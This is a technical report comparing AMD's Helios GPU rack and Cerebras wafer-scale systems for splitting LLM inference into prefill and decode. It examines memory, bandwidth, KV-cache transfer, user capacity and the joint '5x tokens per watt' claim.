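Helios is a liquid-cooled cabinet 1.2 meters wide. According to AMD's white paper on the hardware, it has 18 compute trays, each with four Instinct MI455X GPUs and one EPYC CPU. Each GPU has 12 stacks of HBM4, which together hold 432 GB and deliver up to 23.3 TB a second. Together, the 72 GPUs have 31 TB of memory and about 1,700 TB a second of bandwidth. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB or a little more, so they would fit on two GPUs.

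A GPU computes faster when the numbers are shorter. At its theoretical peak, an MI455X performs 5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 20 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and 40 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers. AMD's product page also lists 10 quadrillion for 16-bit numbers "with structured sparsity", which means the chip skips multiplications by zero. This works only if the model's zeros follow a fixed pattern. The 8-bit and 4-bit figures, which are for AMD's main AI formats, don't assume sparsity.

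Six trays in the middle of the rack hold 12 Ethernet switches. Each switch has copper links to all 72 GPUs, so any GPU can reach any other through a single switch. Each GPU can exchange 3.6 TB a second with the rest of the rack, counting both directions. Its links to other racks carry up to 0.6 TB a second, a sixth as much.

AMD gives no power figure in either document. The only available figures come from a news site, algeriatech.news, which puts a full rack at close to 245 kilowatts (kW) and each GPU at more than 2 kW. The rack figure is plausible, since 72 GPUs at 2 kW would use 144 kW and leave about 100 kW for the CPUs, switches, network cards and losses. But a single news site is weak evidence, and every comparison per watt below depends on this figure.

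### The wafer and its successors

Cerebras released the WSE-3, the third generation of its Wafer-Scale Engine, in 2024. It has 900,000 small cores and 44 GB of SRAM, or about 49 KB per core. All the cores can read their own memory at once, which gives the wafer a bandwidth of 21,600 TB a second. GPUs have SRAM too, but the largest block on an MI455X is a 192 MB cache, far too small to hold a model.

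Cerebras sells the WSE-3 in a system called the CS-3, which holds one wafer. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) estimates the wafer's power at about 27 kW, while Xie, Shan and Chu's *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (2026) puts the CS-3 at 23 kW.

In a press release, Cerebras (2026) rated the CS-3 at 125 quadrillion operations a second without mentioning precision or sparsity. ServeTheHome labels the same number as 16-bit and sparse, and StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* labels the newer system's figures the same way. An ordinary model, with few zeros to skip, would run much more slowly. For the previous wafer, the WSE-2, ServeTheHome lists 75 quadrillion sparse operations a second, but Gwennap reported 7.5 quadrillion in *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture*. If the same tenfold gap applies to the WSE-3, its dense speed (the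 speed with no zeros skipped) is about 12.5 quadrillion operations a second.

On 18 August 2026, less than four weeks after the AMD announcement, Cerebras introduced the CS-4, a rack with three WSE-3 Turbo wafers. These are essentially WSE-3s running at twice the clock speed. Compute, memory bandwidth and external links double, but the SRAM stays at 44 GB per wafer because the silicon is the same.

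Cerebras also claims up to ten times the throughput per watt for the CS-4 compared with the CS-3, which is hard to reconcile with the specifications. Xie and colleagues estimate that the rack draws 125 to 135 kW, slightly less than twice the previous power per wafer. They point out that doubling the speed for almost twice the power improves throughput per watt only slightly at best. The rest of the tenfold gain would have to come from something other than the wafer, such as better software or a separate machine for prefill, but Cerebras gave no breakdown.

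The joint service runs on Cerebras's older system, the CS-3. In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, written for Cerebras on 17 November, Talpade (2026) describes a production deployment in which AMD Instinct GPUs process the prompts and CS-3s write the answers. Talpade doesn't say which Instinct GPUs these are, so they may not be the MI455Xs in Helios. The CS-4 could join later, as Cerebras named Helios as a prefill partner for it and said shipments would begin in the third quarter. According to Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, a partnership that Cerebras announced with Nvidia on 1 December also begins with CS-3s, with the CS-4 and CS-5 to follow on a 2027 roadmap.

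Cerebras has promised up to 10,000 tokens per second per user from the CS-5, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Its successor, the CS-6, would stack a layer of DRAM, the slower, denser memory used in HBM, on top of the wafer. This would be the first change to substantially ease the shortage of memory on each wafer.

### The figures side by side

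All the speeds in this table are theoretical peaks. The 16-bit figures for Helios are 72 times those for one GPU, and the dense figures for the Cerebras systems are estimates based on the WSE-2.

| | One MI455X GPU | Helios rack (72 GPUs) | CS-3 (1 wafer) | CS-4 (3 wafers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 432 GB HBM4 | 31,000 GB HBM4 | 44 GB SRAM | 132 GB SRAM |
| Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | 23.3 | 1,700 | 21,600 | 129,600 |
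| 16-bit compute, dense (quadrillion operations a second) | 5 | 360 | about 12.5 | about 75 |
| 16-bit compute, sparse | 10 | 730 | 125 | 750 |
| 8-bit compute, dense | 20 | 1,400 | not given | not given |
| 4-bit compute, dense | 40 | 2,900 | not given | not given |
| Internal links (TB a second) | – | 260 | 26,700 | 160,500 |
| Links to other systems (TB a second) | 0.6 | 43 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| Power (kW) | over 2 | about 245 | 23–27 | 125–135 |

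The sparse figures aren't comparable across companies. AMD's assumes that skipping zeros doubles the speed, while Cerebras' appears to assume a tenfold gain.

### How a wafer runs a model

A GPU fetches the weights from HBM on every pass. On a wafer, software loads the weights into SRAM before the service starts, and they stay there, with each core holding a small share. The row of numbers that represents the token travels across the wafer. The cores multiply it by the weights they hold, and the wafer's internal network combines their partial results into the input for the next layer.

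Large models don't fit on one wafer, so Cerebras splits their layers across several wafers connected in a chain. The first wafer runs the first few layers and sends its result to the second, which runs the next few, until the last wafer produces the scores for the next token. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) describes this for Kimi K3, a newer model with about 3 trillion parameters. For Kimi K2.6, each transfer between wafers consists of 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes at 2 bytes each. This is so little data that the wafer's narrow external links are not a serious limitation.

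This arrangement is a pipeline in which one user's token is on only one wafer at a time. The user's next token can't start until that one has left the last wafer, so a single user would leave most of the wafers idle. Other users' tokens can use the idle wafers without slowing anyone down until two tokens need the same wafer at the same time. A long prompt can fill the pipeline by itself, because its tokens are all available at the start and can follow each other through the wafers.

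#### How many wafers does Kimi need?

The weights alone set a minimum, before any space for the KV cache:

4 bits: 1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB, and 500 ÷ 44 = 11.4, so 12 wafers

8 bits: 1 trillion × 1 byte = 1,000 GB, and 1,000 ÷ 44 = 22.7, so 23 wafers

The true number of wafers is probably higher, because some of the weights take more than 4 bits. Kimi K2.5, a model of about the same size, has roughly 560 GB of weights, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (2026), a summary of a post by the internet company Cloudflare. That would need 13 wafers.

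Each wafer also has to hold whole layers, because Xie and colleagues think the links between wafers are too slow for a layer of experts to span more than one. If 560 GB is divided evenly among 61 layers, each takes about 9.2 GB, so a wafer has room for four and the model needs 16 wafers. At 8 bits, each layer takes at least 16 GB, so a wafer has room for only two and the model needs 31.

Sixteen CS-3s would draw roughly 370 to 430 kW, more than a whole Helios rack, to hold a model that fits on two of the rack's GPUs. The wafers also need memory for users' conversations. Owen (2026) notes in *How Cerebras runs a 3T-parameter model on 44 GB chips* that, according to Cerebras, on-chip memory limits how many requests can run at once. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, needs at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at a time. They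 estimate that the larger setup would cost more than $20 million and draw about a megawatt.

#### The delay between wafers

Each handover also adds a delay of about 5 microseconds on the CS-3 and as little as 2 on the CS-4, so a trip through 16 CS-3 wafers and back to the start adds 80 microseconds to each token. At 1,000 tokens per second, that is 8% of the 1,000 microseconds each token takes. This is tolerable, but the total delay grows with the size of the model.

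On its CS-4 product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, Cerebras promises more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion parameters. The time needed for handovers between wafers casts doubt on this claim. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs at least 569 wafers. At 2 microseconds each, the handovers alone would take 1.1 milliseconds per token, which would limit a plain pipeline to less than 900 tokens per second before any computation. The claim could still hold if each pass yields more than one token, as it can with speculative decoding.

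### What limits each machine?

The machine balance used in the roofline rule is about 216 operations per byte for an MI455X with 16-bit numbers, 860 with 8-bit and 1,700 with 4-bit. For the WSE-3, it is about 0.6 by the dense estimate and 5.8 by the sparse one. The Turbo has the same balance as the WSE-3 because it doubles both compute speed and bandwidth.

#### Prefill

Processing a long prompt takes thousands of operations per byte, so arithmetic limits both machines, and the relevant comparison is arithmetic per kilowatt. On dense 16-bit numbers, Helios peaks at about 1.5 quadrillion operations a second per kilowatt and the CS-3 at about 0.5. If the model can use 8-bit arithmetic, Helios reaches about 6, or 12 times the wafer's figure. The wafer's very high bandwidth hardly helps, and Xie and colleagues likewise conclude that the wafer is poorly suited to prefill.

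The order reverses on the sparse figures, with about 5 for the CS-3 and 3 for Helios, but this would require a model in which the great majority of multiplications involve a zero. For ordinary models, processing prompts on a wafer seems to use electricity inefficiently.

#### Decode

In the earlier example with a 100,000-token prompt, each token of the answer requires about 0.9 trillion operations and 23 GB of memory reads, or 40 operations per byte. The table shows the shortest possible times for one token. The Helios times assume that all 72 GPUs work on the token together. The Cerebras times use the speed of a single wafer, because the token is on only one wafer at a time.

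| | Helios rack | CS-3 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 23 GB | 14 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| Arithmetic (16-bit, dense) | 2.5 microseconds | about 70 microseconds |

Memory bandwidth limits Helios. Batching doesn't change this, because the users' caches keep the work below about 130 operations per byte, and the GPU can do 216 operations in the time it takes to read a byte.

The wafer's memory is so fast that arithmetic becomes the limit even in decode. This holds even with the sparse figure, which cuts the arithmetic time to about 7 microseconds. In its CS-4 release, Cerebras called memory bandwidth "the determining factor in driving speed and throughput", which is true of a GPU but doubtful for the wafer. Comparing the wafer with the Turbo can't show which factor is the limit, because the Turbo doubles both arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

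Helios's lead in the table doesn't hold in practice. Xie and colleagues expect about 2,000 tokens per second per user from a CS-3 on the largest models, against a realistic 100 from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. To reach the time in the table, 72 GPUs would have to split every layer between them and exchange partial results at least 61 times per token. Starting and synchronizing their programs adds further delays. A wafer does most of that exchange on one piece of silicon. Even so, 2,000 tokens per second means 500 microseconds per token, several times what the arithmetic and the handovers require, so both machines spend most of their time on delays that aren't listed in their specifications.

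The wafer's main advantage in decode is probably that it wastes less time between steps, which its bandwidth makes possible. Its main weakness is memory capacity. After loading Kimi's weights, a Helios rack has about 30 TB left for users' caches, while 16 wafers have less than 150 GB in total.

### Does the wafer have 2,000 times the bandwidth of an Nvidia GPU?

In the July interview reported by SiliconANGLE, Julie Choi, Cerebras' marketing chief, explained the wafer's role in decode by saying that it has "2,000 times more" memory bandwidth than Nvidia GPUs. Choi didn't say which wafer or which GPU. The answer varies a great deal with the choice, and even more with the unit of comparison:

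| Cerebras' bandwidth as a multiple of Nvidia's | WSE-3 | WSE-3 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| One wafer and one Blackwell GPU (8 TB a second) | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| One wafer and one Rubin GPU (22 TB a second) | 980 | 1,960 |
| One Cerebras rack and one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 27 | 82 |
| Per kilowatt, against the same Rubin rack | about 125–145 | about 150–160 |

The Rubin figure comes from xpu.pub and is consistent with AMD's (2026) statement that Helios has 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Rubin rack. The Cerebras racks hold two WSE-3s or three Turbos. The last row is only a rough estimate because it uses the Helios power estimate of 245 kW for the Nvidia rack too.

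Chip for chip, the claim is about right for the Turbo and Rubin, and Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras used this comparison to market the CS-4. But Choi spoke three weeks before the CS-4 launch, and the wafer then on sale, which the joint service also uses, has about 980 times Rubin's bandwidth. That wafer has more than 2,000 times the bandwidth of the older Blackwell GPU, so the claim is defensible if Choi meant Blackwell. Talpade made a clearer error in November by claiming 5,400 times the bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU. That ratio is for the Turbo, but the service Talpade was describing runs on the WSE-3, which has 2,700 times Blackwell's bandwidth.

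A bigger problem is that the "chips" being compared are very different. Cerebras' is a whole wafer that draws at least 23 kW, and nobody runs a large model on a single GPU when speed matters. The advantage per kilowatt is still more than a hundredfold, but that is less than a tenth of the headline number.

For one user waiting on one answer, the ratio is smaller still. The 72 GPUs in a rack can in principle all read their share of the weights at once for the same token, whereas the wafers in a pipeline work one after another. The fair comparison is therefore between one wafer and a whole rack of Rubins. The WSE-3 has 14 times the rack's bandwidth, and the Turbo has 27 times. Cerebras claims the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than GPUs, which is close to the Turbo figure.

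The agreement may be partly luck, given how much time goes to other delays. The speed claim also rests on Cerebras's report of more than 4,400 tokens per second per user on GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, its weights would fit on two wafers, so a token makes far fewer handovers than it would with Kimi. *Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip by Doubling Power*, from Futurum Group, cautions that the wafer still has only 44 GB of memory. A single Rubin GPU has 288 GB, six and a half times as much.

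## How would a request pass from Helios to the wafer?

AMD and Cerebras didn't explain in July how their machines connect, but Cerebras has since described the connection's main parts. On 17 November, Talpade said software called KV Portal moves the KV cache from the GPUs to the wafers. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's CPU. In Cerebras' similar system with Nvidia, KV Portal runs on the GPUs and the data travels over Ethernet, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026). The AMD version probably works similarly, because the receiving end is the same.

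The rest of the software is fairly conventional. A framework assigns each request to a prefill machine and a decode machine and tracks which machines are working. The GPUs run vLLM or SGLang, two open-source inference programs, and the wafers run Cerebras' own engine. Data center operators can take the whole package or only the wafer engine and KV Portal, and supply the rest themselves. The smaller package includes a mock decode machine, so engineers can test their side without a wafer.

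AMD has tools that could fit the smaller package. Its Infera coordinates vLLM and SGLang across many machines. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* describes MORI-IO, AMD's RDMA connector for KV caches, which the company contributed to vLLM. However, KV Portal would have to handle any cache transfer to a wafer.

### Routing and the first token

A request reaches a router before it reaches Helios or the wafer. In a typical sequence that AWS documents for its Trainium chips, a proxy server sends the prompt to a prefill server with a limit of one output token, then passes the request and the cache-transfer parameters to a decode server. The answer streams back through the proxy. A router for the joint service would also need to check that the wafers have capacity, since Helios would otherwise finish processing prompts before a wafer was free to generate the answers.

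Systems differ on which machine generates the first token. In *HAWK* (2026), a design that pairs GPUs with another type of AI chip, the prefill machine does. In the AWS design, the decode server generates the entire answer. The cache transfer adds to the time to first token if the wafer generates the entire answer, but it delays only the second token if the GPU generates the first and the user can see it immediately.

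Spreading a request over two machines also creates more ways for it to fail. Nancy Zheng, who runs inference engineering at Cerebras, listed several difficulties in the abstract of a November talk at QCon San Francisco, *Inside the Disaggregated Architecture Serving LLM Inference* (2026). They include debugging requests that move between processors and handling failures without disrupting answers in progress. She wrote that the interconnect "quickly becomes the most critical part of the system".

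### Sending the cache

Kimi K2.6's cache for the 100,000-token prompt in the earlier example is 7.0 GB (61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes × 100,000 tokens). An 800-gigabit link carries at most 100 GB a second, so the transfer takes about 70 ms.

Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with about 32 billion parameters, doesn't compress its cache. It has 64 layers, each with 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers:

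2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes per token

This agrees with *HBM Is Not All You Need* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which puts the model's cache at about 2 GB for 8,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, the cache would be 26 GB.

The table compares the two models. The prefill times assume two of Helios' MI455X GPUs running at their theoretical 16-bit peak.

| | Kimi K2.6 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
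| Cache for 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 26 GB |
| Time to send the whole cache | 70 ms | 260 ms |
| Time to send one layer's cache | 1.2 ms | 4.1 ms |
| Prefill time | 1.9 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Software can overlap nearly all of the transfer with computation. The GPUs can send each layer's cache as soon as that layer has processed the prompt, while they work on the next layer. Each of Kimi's layers takes about 31 ms to compute, and its cache takes just over 1 ms to send. When prefill ends, only the last layer's cache remains to be sent, which cuts the added delay from 70 ms to about 1 ms for Kimi and from 260 ms to about 4 ms for Qwen. The transfer would fall behind the computation only on a link slower than about 30 gigabits a second for Kimi, or 125 for Qwen.

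Using more GPUs shortens prefill, which leaves less time to send the cache while prefill is still running. All 72 GPUs in a Helios rack could in theory process the prompt in about 50 ms, which is less time than one 800-gigabit link would take to send Kimi's cache. But the work would be spread over GPUs with their own external links, so the rack could send the cache over many links at once.

If Helios sent each layer as early as possible, the first layers would occupy the wafers' scarce memory for almost two seconds before decode began, while generating the 1,000-token answer takes only half a second at 2,000 tokens per second. It would be better to keep finished layers in Helios' much larger memory and start sending them about 70 ms before prefill ends. This wouldn't make the user wait longer, and the wafers could serve someone else in the meantime.

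Even a transfer that doesn't overlap with other work can be worthwhile. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) compares the transfer time with the time that faster decode saves over the whole answer. At the earlier estimates of 100 tokens per second for a GPU and 2,000 for a CS-3, the wafer saves 9.5 ms per token, so it makes up for Kimi's 70 ms transfer after eight tokens.

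### Converting between two formats

The cache may also have to be converted on the way, because chip makers use different number formats for their fastest arithmetic and arrange the numbers in memory differently. On the Cerebras side, each layer's cache has to reach the wafer that holds that layer, and then the right cores on that wafer.

Wei and colleagues built a working system with this problem. It ran prefill on four cards from the chip company Tenstorrent and decode on an Nvidia A100. Tenstorrent's format uses 8 bits per number, with one exponent shared by a block of numbers, and arranges the numbers in 32-by-32 tiles. Nvidia's software took 16-bit numbers in rows.

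Wei and colleagues sent the raw bytes and converted them as the attention software read them, using integer units that are mostly idle during decode. Converting before the transfer would have doubled the data on the network, and converting in a separate step afterwards would have required another pass through the A100's memory. Their software could rebuild a whole request's cache in about 1.5 ms, compared with 72 ms for a simple method, and decode throughput stayed within 1% of a version with no conversion.

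This method might suit a wafer less well. By the estimates above, arithmetic limits the wafer's speed even during decode, so it may have little computing capacity to spare for converting the cache. Helios could convert the cache before sending it, which would not add traffic if the wafers also store it in 8 bits. Chieng assumes an 8-bit cache in Cerebras' example for Kimi K3.

Mixing formats could also make answers less accurate, since the machine writing the answer works from numbers that another machine has rounded. Wei and colleagues tested this on AIME, a mathematics contest for US high school students:

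| Score on AIME (%) | 16-bit throughout | 8-bit prefill, 16-bit decode | 8-bit throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 2024 problems | 85.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2025 problems | 86.7 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2024 problems | 75.5 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 2025 problems | 67.8 | 66.7 | 75.3 |

The mixed system scored about the same as one using 16 bits throughout. Wei and colleagues also conclude that 8-bit decode hurts accuracy, but this holds only for the larger model. The smaller model scored 7.5 points higher on the 2025 problems with 8 bits throughout, probably by chance. A test this noisy can't rule out a small loss from mixing formats.

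### Results from mixed hardware

Wei and colleagues compared their system with two A100s, one for each stage. They measured goodput, the number of requests per second a system can serve while at least 90% meet their latency targets. The mixed system's goodput was 2.3 times that of the A100s on an 8-billion-parameter model, 3.2 times on a 14-billion-parameter model and 1.85 times on Qwen3-32B. On a 4-billion-parameter model with short prompts, its goodput was only about half that of the A100s. A single A100 could process those prompts faster than the Tenstorrent cards.

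The four cards cost about a third as much as one A100, so the advantage per dollar was larger, at 3 to 4.8 times for the three bigger models. But the latency targets allowed 60 to 240 ms per token, or about 4 to 17 tokens per second. The results show that chips from two companies can share a request efficiently, but at speeds far below Cerebras'.

Usami and colleagues tested hardware that is closer to a wafer. They compared an A100 with a GroqRack, a 72-card system from the chip company Groq that keeps the whole model in SRAM. Running Llama 2 7B, the A100 processed a 1,600-token prompt in 0.1 seconds, while the GroqRack took 4.1 seconds. In decode, the A100 took 12 to 14 ms per token and the GroqRack about 3 ms. The GroqRack's prefill was slower partly because Groq's software fed in the prompt one token at a time.

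Usami and colleagues then calculated how fast the A100 and GroqRack would be together, with the A100 doing prefill and the GroqRack doing decode. With a 25-gigabit link, the pair would answer faster than the A100 alone unless the prompt was more than about 42 to 52 times as long as the answer. With a 100-gigabit link, that limit rose to between 169 and 203 times. The prompt in this report's example is 100 times as long as the answer, so the pair would be faster than the A100 alone only on the 100-gigabit link.

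Those limits come from a model without compressed attention, and they assume that none of the transfer overlaps with prefill. Usami and colleagues did not connect the two machines, and they note that there was no standard way to move a KV cache between a GPU and another kind of accelerator. Cerebras now has a way to do this for its own wafers, called KV Portal.

Other evidence is weaker. *HAWK* assumes that neural processing units, chips designed for AI, can match GPUs in decode while using resources more efficiently. Wei and colleagues cite two proposals from 2025, one for a pair of specialized chips and one for GPUs from different vendors, but both were only simulated.

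Mixed hardware also makes scheduling harder because, as Xie and colleagues point out, buyers fix the ratio of prefill to decode machines when they order them. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes placing prefill in a separate cluster, possibly in another data center, so that prefill and decode capacity can grow independently. This requires sending the cache over a slower link.

Cerebras' GPUs have other uses. NVIDIA describes operators moving its GPUs between prompt processing and unrelated work as demand changes, and Instinct GPUs could presumably do the same. GPUs could also take over some decode when the wafers are full, as Usami and colleagues suggest for Groq. But moving a user from a wafer to a GPU might cut their speed from 2,000 tokens per second to 100.

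### How many users fit on the wafers?

The GroqRack could hold only one request at a time because Llama 2 7B and a single 4,096-token cache nearly filled its memory. A wafer has much more memory, but that memory still limits how many requests it can hold at once.

Kimi K2.6's weights take up about 9.2 GB per layer. With four layers on a 44 GB wafer, about 7.3 GB remains. A 100,000-token conversation needs 115 MB per layer, or 461 MB on that wafer, so there is room for 15 users. Cerebras could make more room by putting fewer layers on each wafer:

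| Layers per wafer | Wafers needed | Users with 100,000 tokens each | Users per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 21 | 47 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 31 | 111 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 61 | 302 | 5.0 |

Roughly doubling the wafers from 16 to 31 makes room for seven times as many users. These figures are upper limits because the wafers also need memory for other working data. After loading the same model, a Helios rack would have room for more than 4,000 such caches.

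Qwen3-32B's weights fit on two wafers at 16 bits per parameter, but the remaining space couldn't hold the uncompressed cache for even one 100,000-token conversation. Three wafers could hold the weights and the caches for two such conversations.

Running out of cache space also wastes computing power. The pipeline needs many requests in progress to keep its stages busy, and Chieng says production systems use many more stages than layers. If only 15 requests fit in memory, many of those stages may be idle.

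Storing the cache in 8 bits instead of 16 would double the number of users. *SmartGen* (2026) cites a scheme that uses 2 bits. *SmartGen* itself reduces network traffic by fetching only the entries that attention selects as most relevant.

Model designers can also reduce the memory that caches need. In 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers, linear attention replaces the growing cache with a small record of fixed size. Cerebras puts two of these layers on each wafer and gives each of the other 24 layers its own wafer, for a total of 59 wafers. Each of those 24 wafers has about 28 GB left for caches. If K3 stores 576 numbers per token in these layers, as K2.6 does, that space would hold the caches for about 190 requests of 256,000 tokens each at 8 bits per number.

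A simpler remedy is to limit the length of conversations. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras with a context of 256,000 tokens instead of the full million.

Cerebras also says it supports moving attention to GPUs, which would hold the caches while the wafers do the rest of the computation. Every token would then cross the network twice per layer. With 61 layers and the CS-3's delay of 5 microseconds per crossing, that adds 610 microseconds per token and limits each user to about 1,600 tokens per second, even before counting computation time. The CS-4's 3-microsecond delay would raise the limit to about 2,700, well below the 4,000 that Xie and colleagues expect from that system.

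### An agent's next turn

Coding agents work in many short turns. Suppose an agent with a 100,000-token history writes a 200-token command, waits for a tool to run it, and receives 1,000 tokens of output. One of the machines must keep the 7 GB cache during the wait, or Helios will have to reprocess the entire history.

If the wafers keep a conversation's cache while a tool runs, Helios needs to send only the cache for the new text, about 70 MB, which takes less than a millisecond. But the stored cache occupies scarce memory until the tool finishes, and a software test can take minutes.

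If Helios keeps the cache, the wafers can serve other users during the wait, but the full 7 GB has to cross again on every turn. Prefill would now finish before the transfer, because two MI455Xs can process the 1,000 new tokens in about 30 ms. Over one 800-gigabit link, the agent would wait another 40 ms for the rest of the cache. The wafers could write 80 of the command's 200 tokens in that time. The link could also carry only about 14 such caches a second, so a busy service would need many links.

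As in other split systems, Helios would also have to process the command again, because the wafers generated it and don't send the command's cache back to Helios.

Storing caches separately between turns can avoid some of this work. Alibaba Cloud sells such a service, and *PolarKV* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that the service reduced time to first token by up to 80%. AMD has a storage system for KV caches called ROCm AIC, which it plans to extend to Helios. With these stores, the GPUs don't have to recompute the cache for earlier text, but the wafers still need the full cache before they can continue.

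The wafers could also process the tool's output themselves, if they still had the history. At the estimated dense speed of a WSE-3, 1,000 new tokens would take about 25 ms, even with only one wafer working at a time. Helios would not be much faster, and using the wafers would avoid sending anything across the network. For agents with short turns, it may therefore be best to use Helios only for the long opening prompt.

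Existing GPU systems often resend a conversation's cached history. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), Moonshot AI's Mooncake and DeepSeek's system choose a decode machine by load on every turn and send it the full cache. Keeping each conversation on the same decode machine avoids most of these transfers, but in a modeled replay the history was still missing from that machine's memory on 7.6% of turns. The share would probably be higher on wafers, which have far less spare memory.

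Agents also sometimes edit their history, for example by deleting old tool output to save space. The keys and values for later text depend on the text before it, so an edit makes the cache out of date from that point on. The GPUs have to recompute the outdated part and send it again. *Callo* (2026) proposes using the outdated cache to make the guesses for speculative decoding.

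## How well supported is the claim of five times more tokens per watt?

The evidence for the fivefold gain is a single footnote in AMD and Cerebras's July release. In the body of the release, the companies say they expect "up to 5x higher tokens per second per watt", without giving the baseline. According to the footnote, AMD Performance Labs and Cerebras modeled the gain in July 2026, with "Kimi 2.6 1T" as the test model. They compared tokens per second per kilowatt for Helios combined with the Wafer-Scale Engine against the Wafer-Scale Engine alone, "at a comparable interactivity point".

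Modeling can mean anything from a spreadsheet to a detailed simulation checked against real machines, and the companies don't say which this was. AMD had only just launched Helios, so it had good reason to model that half. But Cerebras had been serving Kimi K2.6 on its wafers since May, so it could have measured their power use for the baseline.

The claim is about efficiency at similar speed, so it doesn't mean that the joint service will deliver answers five times as fast. The companies didn't compare the pair with Helios alone, which might well produce more tokens per watt than either setup for users who can accept slower answers. They also didn't compare it with Nvidia, which makes large efficiency claims of its own.

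### What the footnote leaves out

The biggest omission is the length of the prompts and answers. Helios only takes over processing the prompts, so the saving depends on how much of the total work that is. It also depends on how much of each prompt was already in the KV cache, which the companies don't disclose either.

They give no interactivity figure, and "comparable" need not mean equal, so part of the gain could come from running the combined system slightly slower. They also don't mention time to first token. An operator can make prefill more efficient by letting prompts queue into fuller batches, and a comparison that ignores the queue would include that efficiency gain without accounting for the added delay.

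The claim also omits the ratio of GPUs to wafers and whether power is measured for the processors, the full racks or the whole building. That choice matters because the systems may need different amounts of power for cooling. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that Cerebras' Oklahoma site chills water to 5°C and warms it to about 21°C before it reaches the wafers. Nvidia's comparable racks accept water at up to 45°C, which outside air can often cool. If Helios also accepts warm water, counting the chillers' power would favor the combined system.

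### A simple model of the gain

Suppose a request uses one unit of energy on wafers alone, and a fraction f of that goes on prefill. Helios does the same prefill for a fraction r of the energy. The combined system then uses (1 − f) for decode and rf for prefill, and the answer has the same number of tokens, so:

gain in tokens per watt = 1 / ((1 − f) + rf)

A fivefold gain requires f = 0.8 / (1 − r). Even if Helios used no energy, prefill would have to account for 80% of the wafers' energy. If Helios needs a tenth of the energy the wafers use for prefill, that share rises to about 89%. If r is above 0.2, no workload can reach a fivefold gain, because the gain can't exceed 1/r.

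#### How much less energy does Helios need?

The machines' peak speeds give a rough value for r. Xie and colleagues put the CS-3's dense speed at 15.6 quadrillion operations a second, for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. That is an eighth of the advertised figure and a little above the 12.5 quadrillion estimated earlier from the previous wafer. At 25 kW, the CS-3 performs about 0.6 quadrillion operations a second per kilowatt. The table compares this with Helios, using the uncertain estimate of 245 kW for a Helios rack.

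| Arithmetic on Helios | Quadrillion operations a second per kW | r | Highest possible gain | f needed for fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.5 | 0.43 | 2.4 | impossible |
| 8-bit | 5.9 | 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.89 |
| 4-bit | 11.8 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.84 |

On these figures, the claim requires Helios to do most of its prefill with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which is realistic for much of the model. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes 4-bit tests of a close relative of K2.6 on AMD's previous GPU. Attention is a harder case, and it makes up about two-thirds of the arithmetic for a 100,000-token prompt. If it had to stay at 16 bits while everything else ran at 4, r would be about 0.3 and the gain would be at most 3.3.

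These are peak speeds, and real machines fall short of them by different amounts. If the wafer falls further short in prefill than the GPUs do, r is lower and the claim is easier to meet.

#### Which requests are mostly prefill?

Arithmetic seems to limit the wafer in both prefill and decode, so the number of operations is a reasonable first estimate of energy use. The next table applies the earlier estimates for Kimi K2.6 to several kinds of request, with r at 0.1. The last column assumes that each operation in decode uses three times as much energy as one in prefill. The factor of three is only an illustration, but decode probably does use more energy per operation, because delays take up much of that stage and wafers draw power during them.

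| Request | New prompt tokens | Answer tokens | f | Gain | Gain if decode costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average in an hour of Kimi's traffic (Qin and colleagues) | 8,590 | 182 | 0.96 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Large code base, short reply | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Medium document, short reply | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Agent's turn with 100,000 tokens cached | 1,000 | 200 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
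| Short question, full answer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Short question, long reasoning | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.0 |

A fivefold gain is therefore quite possible for long, fresh prompts with short answers. Kimi's traffic fit that pattern in figures from 2024, before reasoning models made answers much longer. For a reasoning model working on a short question, the split saves almost nothing.

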